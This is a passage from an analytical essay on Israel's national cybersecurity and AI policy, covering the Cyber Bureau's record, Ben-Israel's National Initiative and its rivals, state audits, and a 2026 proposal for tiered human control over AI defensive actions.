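He also thought a small country could compete in cybersecurity because the field needs no heavy infrastructure. Israel's size therefore matters less than it would in building aircraft or ships.

The Bureau's early spending followed this plan. Tel Aviv University lists 80 million shekels over two years for companies' research, 32 million for academic research, 16 million for scholarships, and 10 million for a programme the Bureau ran with MAFAT to fund technology with both civilian and military uses. These total 138 million for 2012 to 2014. Tabansky puts the Bureau's budget at about 500 million a year, so the listed programmes make up less than a tenth of three years' budget. The list is incomplete, and nobody has published a full account of the remaining spending.

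But the three sectors also compete for skilled analysts, and companies usually pay the most. The government knew this in 2011, when Resolution 3611 gave an official two weeks to find a solution to "the high salaries needed to staff the Bureau". If industry grows faster than the supply of trained people, it can weaken the agencies and universities it depends on.

Officials point to the industry's growth as proof that the policy worked. In 2020 Unna told Limor that exports of cyber defence products had reached $6.5 billion in 2019, up 600% since 2011. Israel had 540 cyber companies, up from 250 ten years earlier, and attracted about 29% of the world's investment in the field. Matania later put the investment share at 40%.

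The timing of the export growth makes it hard to credit the policy with most of it. A rise of 600% to $6.5 billion implies exports of about $0.9 billion in 2011. The Bureau put exports in 2014 at about $6 billion, double the 2013 figure. Housen-Couriel (2017), in *National Cyber Security Organisation*, cites the Bureau's estimate that Israel then had 8% of the world market. On these figures, nearly all the growth came in the Bureau's first three years, and exports rose by only about 8% in the next five.

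The jump in sales from $3 billion to $6 billion in a single year suggests that existing companies were selling more, or that the Bureau had begun to count more companies. Teaching and research take longer to affect sales. The Bureau supported a three-year course for teenagers from outlying areas, but a pupil who began it in 2013 would have finished in 2016 and then served in the army, so could hardly have joined a company before 2019. Check Point, the firewall maker that Ben-Israel cites as an example of Israeli strength, was founded in 1993.

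The goal of reaching the top five is also a poor measure of the first task force's influence. A comparison of 23 countries published in early 2012, when the Bureau had barely opened, gave Israel the top grade for cyber defence, along with Sweden and Finland. That result reflects the arrangements of 2002 and the skills of the army and industry more than the task force's proposals.

Policy may have helped in other ways. Unna said that many foreign governments would not deal with Israeli companies unless the state backed them, and that he had signed 15 agreements to provide this backing. Government grants may also have kept some young companies in business. A fair test would compare cyber companies with Israeli technology companies that had no national programme supporting them, but none of the published accounts does this.

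*The National Cyber-Strategy of Israel and the INCB* (Tabansky and Ben Israel, 2015) lists a marked increase in education and research among the Bureau's successes. It is a chapter of their book *Cybersecurity in Israel*, and in the book's acknowledgements they thank the Bureau for supporting the publication. Ben-Israel was therefore assessing a body that he had proposed and that had supported his book. Much of the other detailed writing on the subject is also by people connected to him, since Tabansky, Levi and Housen-Couriel have all held research posts at his university's centres.

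### The centre, the conference and outside posts

The Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center at Tel Aviv University was a joint project with the Bureau, which supports the centre's research fund. The university says the centre has 50 faculty members and over 200 researchers, in subjects from cryptography to law. Ben-Israel has headed it since 2014, so his 2011 recommendation brought public money to an institution he later ran. The policy was not made for his university alone, since the centre is one of six such centres at Israeli universities.

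It is uncertain whether he still heads the centre in 2026. The university's undated profile lists him in the post, but the latest dated confirmation is from the centre's June 2023 conference, when *Israel has found itself at forefront of AI capabilities for law enforcement* (Aitken and Friling, 2023) called him its director.

In 2011 his workshop began holding the conference now called Cyber Week, which has become the main public meeting place for Israeli cyber officials, companies and foreign guests. The Authority introduced itself there in June 2017 to an audience of 600.

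In his Israel Hayom interview at that meeting, Ben-Israel discussed Russian interference in the 2016 American election. He said the Russians had mixed stolen files with invented ones, and that most of the "interesting" ones were fabricated. American intelligence agencies had reported in January 2017 that the material released through WikiLeaks contained no evident forgeries. He was right that the attack worked through leaks rather than voting machines, but the leaked documents were largely real, which makes such an attack harder to answer than he suggested.

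From 2017 to 2019 Ben-Israel was a member of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group of former officials, engineers and academics. Its final report proposed eight rules of conduct for states and companies. One would ban attacks on the "public core" of the internet, the shared systems that direct traffic and translate names into addresses. Another would protect the technical infrastructure of elections. The members published the report jointly, so it does not show what Ben-Israel contributed.

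He also joined the board of Cyber 2.0, an Israeli company whose product is meant to stop attacks from spreading within and between networks. He told The Jerusalem Post that he had seen thousands of cyber products and that this was "the only one that can fully address all kinds of attacks". The company had offered $100,000 to anyone who could break in at an event in Atlanta, and hundreds of people failed.

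That is poor evidence for such a large claim, and falls short of the testing Ben-Israel asked of intelligence analysts. A contest with a time limit and rules set by the company leaves out much of what a real attacker can do, such as bribing an employee or spending a year on preparation. Ben-Israel's colleague Tabansky writes that advanced experts "never promise complete defense". Ben-Israel was also a director of the company, so he had an interest in its success.

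### The Directorate in late 2026

Yossi Karadi, a former military intelligence officer, has led the Directorate since March 2025. On 7 October 2026 he sent a strategy document to heads of government and cyber agencies abroad. Halperin (2026), in *Cyber Directorate Warns World Leaders*, reported it as a warning that people are about to lose control of AI agents and models. Gelfand (2026), in *What May Be Delegated to a Machine*, more precisely identified Karadi's main concern as how much authority people hand to these systems, rather than how capable they are.

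*Head of the Cyber Directorate Warns of Artificial Intelligence* (Kempinski, 2026) gives the fullest account. Attacks are becoming too fast for a person to approve every response, so defenders will have to let AI systems act alone. Karadi's example is a system that detects an attack through an unknown flaw and has seconds to decide whether to cut off part of a network. The right decision stops the attack, but a mistake may shut down a hospital or the electricity supply.

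He proposes that each country sort such actions into four levels:

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Fully delegated | The AI system |
| Delegated within limits | The AI system, under rules that people set in advance |
| Approval required | A person, before the system acts |
| Irreversible national consequences | People only |

The third level is the difficult one. If an attack leaves only seconds to respond, requiring approval may in effect forbid the action, and an official who has to answer at once may just approve whatever the system proposes. Governments would have to settle most of these cases beforehand, for example by letting a system isolate an office network but never a hospital's. The fourth level also depends on knowing which consequences are irreversible. For example, engineers can restore a hospital's power, but a patient may already have died during the cut.

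Karadi said at Cyber Week on 10 November that Iran was using AI to develop new means of attack, and that a country could lose to a long series of small attacks if it recovered too slowly between them (Kempinski, 2026, *Not Only Nuclear Weapons*). On 6 December he declared that the internet was no longer secure (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel's cyber chief warns internet security at risk*). AI had found weaknesses in the encryption that protects most traffic, and he urged the whole country to move quickly to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different mathematics. American agencies had given similar advice days earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose tests found the weaknesses, said there was no immediate threat to the public.

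The Directorate has limited power to make Israeli companies follow such advice. The State Comptroller of Israel (2024) found that Israel lacked the regulation needed to make organisations protect themselves, and cited the Directorate's estimate that attacks had cost about 12 billion shekels in 2024. In February 2015, the cabinet had asked for a draft cyber law within six months. More than ten years later, All Israel News quoted Karadi welcoming a law that was still a proposal.

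## What did he propose for AI, and what did the government do?

In 2018 Netanyahu again turned to Ben-Israel and Matania, this time for a national AI plan. The project took shape between February and July. In May the chief of staff of the National Security Council, on Netanyahu's instructions, appointed the two men to lead it. They called it the National Initiative for Secured Intelligent Systems, with "intelligent systems" meaning AI and related technologies such as robotics, sensors and advanced computing. Ben-Israel wanted "secured" in the name because the more a country depends on computers, the more it has to lose from an attack on them.

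About 300 people from the government, the army, universities and industry took part in 15 working groups. The final report, published in September 2020, set the same goal as the 2011 cyber plan, which was to place Israel among the world's top five countries within five years.

### The case for a national plan

The report treated intelligent systems as the latest of three stages in the history of computing. In *Harnessing Innovation*, an English paper based largely on the report, Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman (2020) called AI "an infrastructure of infrastructures". They meant that AI, like electricity, improves many other services, and that a country strong in AI will find it easier to lead in the technologies built on it.

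They also gave a reason particular to Israel. Its population was growing by 1.9% a year, against an average of 0.54% in the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and over 40% of Israelis lived on less than 7% of the land. Hospitals and roads were already overloaded. The report therefore proposed national projects in four fields:

- In health, remote care and faster sorting of emergency patients.
- In transport, smart traffic lights across one metropolitan area.
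- In agriculture, early detection of crop pests and diseases.
- In security, a system to help the government predict and manage crises.

This argument supports using AI more than building it, because a hospital can shorten its queues with an imported system. The usual reply is that a foreign supplier can raise its price or cut off access.

The report also listed Israel's small size as an advantage. This has some merit, because Israel gives every citizen an identity number, which makes it easier to link records held by different agencies. But Ben-Israel's point that cyber needs no heavy infrastructure does not apply to the largest AI models. In 2019 people in the industry expected the computers for a national AI programme to cost about NIS 500 million over five years, excluding storage and communications. By 2025 a government committee wanted NIS 18 billion for a supercomputer, 36 times as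 much.

### The budget

The plan's budget was NIS 10 billion over five years. Each year the government would move NIS 1 billion from existing research funds and add NIS 1 billion of new money.

*Israel's national AI plan unveiled*, a November 2019 article in the business newspaper Globes about the draft plan, explains how the planners chose the size of the budget. The government was spending about NIS 10 billion a year on research and development. The planners assumed that overtaking countries with a head start would take 10–20% of that, or NIS 1–2 billion a year. The final report asked for the top of that range. By comparison, the whole cyber programme had cost NIS 2.5 billion.

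The 10–20% figure is a judgement about priorities, not a costing of what Israel needed to buy. If the NIS 1 billion a year had come out of the same NIS 10 billion, other fields of research would have lost about a tenth of their government money.

Ben-Israel expected the investment to pay for itself, and Globes added that even a 1% share of the world AI market would bring a huge return. But the government recovers only part of any extra sales, through taxes, and many of those sales would have happened anyway. Investment in Israeli AI projects had grown from $305 million in 2011 to $4 billion in 2019, before the plan existed.

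### Risk and regulation

The report warned that people lose some control when algorithms can alter themselves, and that attackers can exploit this. An ordinary program behaves the same way until someone changes its code, but a system that keeps learning also changes with its data. Suppose a tax authority's fraud detector learns from the returns that inspectors approve. Without breaking into the computer, a gang could file honest returns in an odd pattern for a year, until the detector treated the pattern as normal, then file fraudulent ones in the same pattern.

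The working group on cyber security also expected attackers to use AI as a weapon. It asked whether anyone could certify an AI system as secure and reliable. The ethics group, under Karin Nahon, distinguished accidents caused by a malfunction from those in which the system works as designed but still hurts someone. It also drew up questions for developers, including how much damage would follow if they lost control of the product.

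The report's remedy was to define prohibited behaviours and build the prohibitions into the systems. This works well when engineers can state the prohibition exactly and enforce it from outside the AI. For example, a water company can fit a valve that caps the chlorine dose regardless of the software's commands. A rule such as "do not mislead the user" is much harder to enforce, because the system has to learn what counts as misleading. The ethics group itself noted that a complex system's behaviour is hard to check in advance.

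The report called for the minimum regulation needed to keep AI ethical without holding back innovation. The ethics group matched the type of rule to the level of risk. It recommended legislation mainly for medium and high risks, and professional standards for medium and low ones. It thought voluntary rules suited low risks, and also high risks where the technology moves too fast for lawmakers.

That last recommendation is the weakest part of the scheme. Developers would be policing themselves where a failure could do the most harm, and the group's own table lists the lack of reliable enforcement as a drawback of voluntary rules. In its favour, a detailed law passed in 2020 would have been out of date within three years. The group also wanted regulators to review their rules constantly and to test new products under supervision before wider use.

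One published criticism is that citizens had no part in the project. France's AI strategy, which the ethics group drew on, had called for a public forum to decide which uses of AI were acceptable. The Israeli group told developers to consult the people who would use a product, but that happens after someone has decided to build it. Patients, for example, might have had a view on how to handle health data. The ethics group put privacy first among the human rights at stake, while the main report called on the government to urgently remove privacy and bureaucratic obstacles to sharing medical records.

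On defence, the report described an AI arms race and made Israel's military technology one of its objectives. The security project was a command system that would collect and analyse data for civilian agencies in normal times and help leaders make decisions in a war, an epidemic or a natural disaster. Daily use makes such a system more likely to work in an emergency, but it also gives the government a permanent reason to pool data about its citizens.

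Ben-Israel's best-documented later remarks on AI date from 2022 and are about money and organisation. They do not show what he now thinks about autonomous weapons or about people losing control of AI.

### The dispute over a central body

The report's most disputed recommendation was a new AI administration in the Prime Minister's Office, modelled on the National Cyber Bureau. It would manage the programme's budget, coordinate the ministries and advise the government. Ben-Israel and Matania thought this essential because at least six civilian and military agencies already dealt with technology, each with its own budget. The report warned that without such a body, further spending on AI might be futile.

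Most of the National Initiative's sub-team on government opposed the idea, as did three members of the Initiative's steering committee, who wrote to Ben-Israel and Matania in November 2019. The three were Yaffa Zilbershats, who chaired the committee that funds universities; Ami Appelbaum, chairman of the Israel Innovation Authority, which supports industrial research; and Asaf Wassercug, deputy budget director at the finance ministry.

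According to Globes' *Critics slam draft national AI plan*, the three complained that they had learned of the recommendations from the media before receiving or discussing the draft. They also asked why the government needed to intervene in an industry attracting over $1 billion a year in private investment. They thought the real shortage was of trained people, and that if the government paid to train them and opened its databases to researchers, uses such as shortening hospital queues would follow without national projects.

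The opponents also said Israel already had a coordinating body, Telem. This forum of the defence, finance and science ministries, the university funders and the Innovation Authority had just prepared a national programme in quantum technology. The opponents thought a new agency would only conflict with the existing ones, and that even cyber had not needed one. Ben-Israel replied that the report was only a draft and that "we will finish the work we started".

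The signatories had their own institutions' powers to protect, and the plan to redirect research money gave them another reason to object. But their question about the private sector was fair. A country with a booming industry may still have too few professors or computers, but its planners then have to say what companies will not provide for themselves.

### Elections and a rival plan

The National Initiative's timing was also unlucky. Ben-Israel and Matania took their draft to Netanyahu in May or June 2019 (accounts differ), shortly after an election that had left him unable to form a government. Ben-Israel later recalled that Netanyahu told them to wait another month, until he had won the next election, because approval without a budget would achieve nothing. The next two elections were also inconclusive.

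In February 2020 Telem appointed its own committee under Orna Berry, a former government chief scientist. The committee finished that December and proposed spending NIS 5.265 billion over five years on people, computing, access to data and regulation. Israel had fewer than 70 university lecturers in AI, so the committee wanted more permanent posts. In its report, which the Israel Innovation Authority (2023) published in English, the committee warned that Israel's government ranked only 20th in the world for AI readiness.

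The stated cost of Telem's plan was about half that of Ben-Israel's. But it was close to the NIS 5 billion of new money in Ben-Israel's plan, so the two may have differed less in what they would have cost the treasury. The plans differed mainly over who would be in charge, and Berry's committee left the question of a managing body for later discussion.

Naftali Bennett's government approved the first phase of Telem's plan in August 2021, with a budget of about NIS 550 million. *Government Resolution No. 212* (2023), the English text of the decision, expressly protected the independence of the universities and the Innovation Authority in a section on a related policy team. The agencies that had opposed a central body therefore kept their powers and received a programme to run.

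### What the Comptroller found

The State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined what happened to both plans. It found that no authorised government forum had ever discussed the National Initiative's recommendations. The Comptroller blamed the National Security Council, which should have set up a team of ministries to advance the recommendations soon after the initiative finished its work, but waited about a year and a half.

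Telem's plan had advanced further, but slowly. By the end of 2023 the agencies had signed agreements for 40% of the first-phase budget.

| Part of the first phase | Approved (NIS million) | Agreements signed (NIS million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 270 | 30 | 11% |
| Hebrew and Arabic language processing | 180 | 138 | 76% |
| Training and recruiting people | 62 | 34 | 55% |
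| Whole phase, including smaller items | 550 | 220 | 40% |

Computing accounted for NIS 240 million of the NIS 330 million left unspent. MAFAT, Ben-Israel's old directorate, was partly blamed because it had not set up the promised infrastructure for training large models and had signed the contract for a Hebrew and Arabic model on the last day of the phase. The university funders awarded about 50 of the roughly 1,000 scholarships that Berry's committee had recommended.

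The cabinet approved a second phase, worth NIS 500 million, in February 2023. The agencies did not sign the agreement to carry it out until September 2024, when the Israel Innovation Authority (2024) announced that the phase would run until 2027. The two phases together came to about a fifth of what Telem's committee had wanted and about a tenth of Ben-Israel's figure.

The Comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, concluded that Israel still had no long-term AI strategy and no body with overall responsibility for one. Globes' *State Comptroller slams gov't for Israel's AI lag* reports that he saw "no justification" for letting changes of government halt a programme that no party opposed. Telem disputed the report's conclusions, according to the business newspaper Calcalist. A few months later the Israel Innovation Authority (2025) called the programme's achievements impressive but accepted that ministries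 had to do more to prepare.

The rankings in the audit are weaker evidence than the spending figures. In the Tortoise index, which compares countries' AI investment, innovation and use, Israel was already fifth in 2019, before Ben-Israel's report came out, and fell to ninth by 2024. The index also includes a score for government strategy, where Israel came 32nd in 2024, so part of the fall reflects the missing strategy itself rather than any resulting harm to research or industry.

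### Strategy or agility

In 2022 Ben-Israel and Berry appeared together at AI Week, the conference Ben-Israel chaired at Tel Aviv University. Both described the lack of a national AI strategy as an advantage. Ben-Israel said Israel had also done very well without a national defence strategy, and that a less orderly system was more agile when new technologies appeared.

This is hard to reconcile with a report that had called spending without central direction potentially futile. Later that year he sounded more like the report again when he said in Ynetnews' *Israel’s AI sector falling behind due to political instability, experts* that the field "needs national coherence and a national budget". He also regretted that Bennett's government had fallen before it could put a further NIS 1 billion into AI.

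He may have meant that ministries can share a budget and a direction without a detailed written strategy. He may also have been playing down his defeat in front of the woman whose plan had replaced his. Either way, the audit gives little support to the idea that the government became more agile. An agile programme would have moved money quickly when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but a year later most of the computing budget was still unspent. Companies are different because they can change course without waiting for a ministry.

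### A central body after all

In 2025 Netanyahu asked Jacob Nagel, a retired brigadier general, to prepare another plan. Nagel's committee proposed spending NIS 25 billion over five years, including NIS 18 billion for the supercomputer with 60,000 Nvidia processors. It also recommended a central AI directorate, much as Ben-Israel and Matania had. INSS's *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*, a critique from a Tel Aviv think tank, counts it as the third such committee and the second whose recommendations the government adopted at least in part. The government had adopted none of the National Initiative's recommendations.

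According to J-Wire's *Israel launches new AI strategy* (2026), the government announced the National AI Directorate on 12 October 2025 as a unit of the Prime Minister's Office under Erez Askal, a former commander of the army's satellite and mapping intelligence unit. Globes' *Dovi Frances to help set up Israel AI National Directorate* had reported that it would grow largely at the expense of the body the Innovation Authority already ran. The directorate was close to what Ben-Israel had wanted six years earlier, but Nagel's advice and the example of the cyber agencies are enough to explain it without Ben-Israel's report.

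The cabinet approved a preliminary work plan in May 2026 and a full national programme on 16 June, according to Israel National News. The details Askal presented in August were much more modest than Nagel's plan. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* lists 30 hours of AI lessons a year for two school grades, an effort to bring back 100 scientists (three had agreed), and a statement of intent to buy up to 100,000 Nvidia processors. At $135,000 each, the processors would cost $13.5 billion, over four times Ben-Israel's entire budget at the 2022 exchange rate. Officials were reportedly willing to settle for 3,000 to 6,000 for government and university use, on top of the roughly 4,000 already in Israel's civilian supercomputer.

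The Directorate had NIS 3 billion for 2026, more in one year than Ben-Israel had wanted, but it published no breakdown. It had also begun to prove the opponents of 2019 partly right by inviting bids for a quantum computer while the Innovation Authority was running its own tender for one. People in the field told Globes that the overlap was confusing possible suppliers. Telem's defenders had used quantum technology as their example of how the agencies could cooperate without a central body.

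In November 2026, Askal made the argument for domestic AI that the National Initiative needed, saying in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns* that Israel must have its own AI capabilities and data centres to keep its independence. Yet in August the government was planning to put its supercomputer in another country, because it could build one there faster. i24NEWS's *Israel’s AI chief* (2026) reported that on 9 November the Directorate launched an institute to work on nine national challenges, including health, education and an ageing population, aiming to complete five missions within a year.
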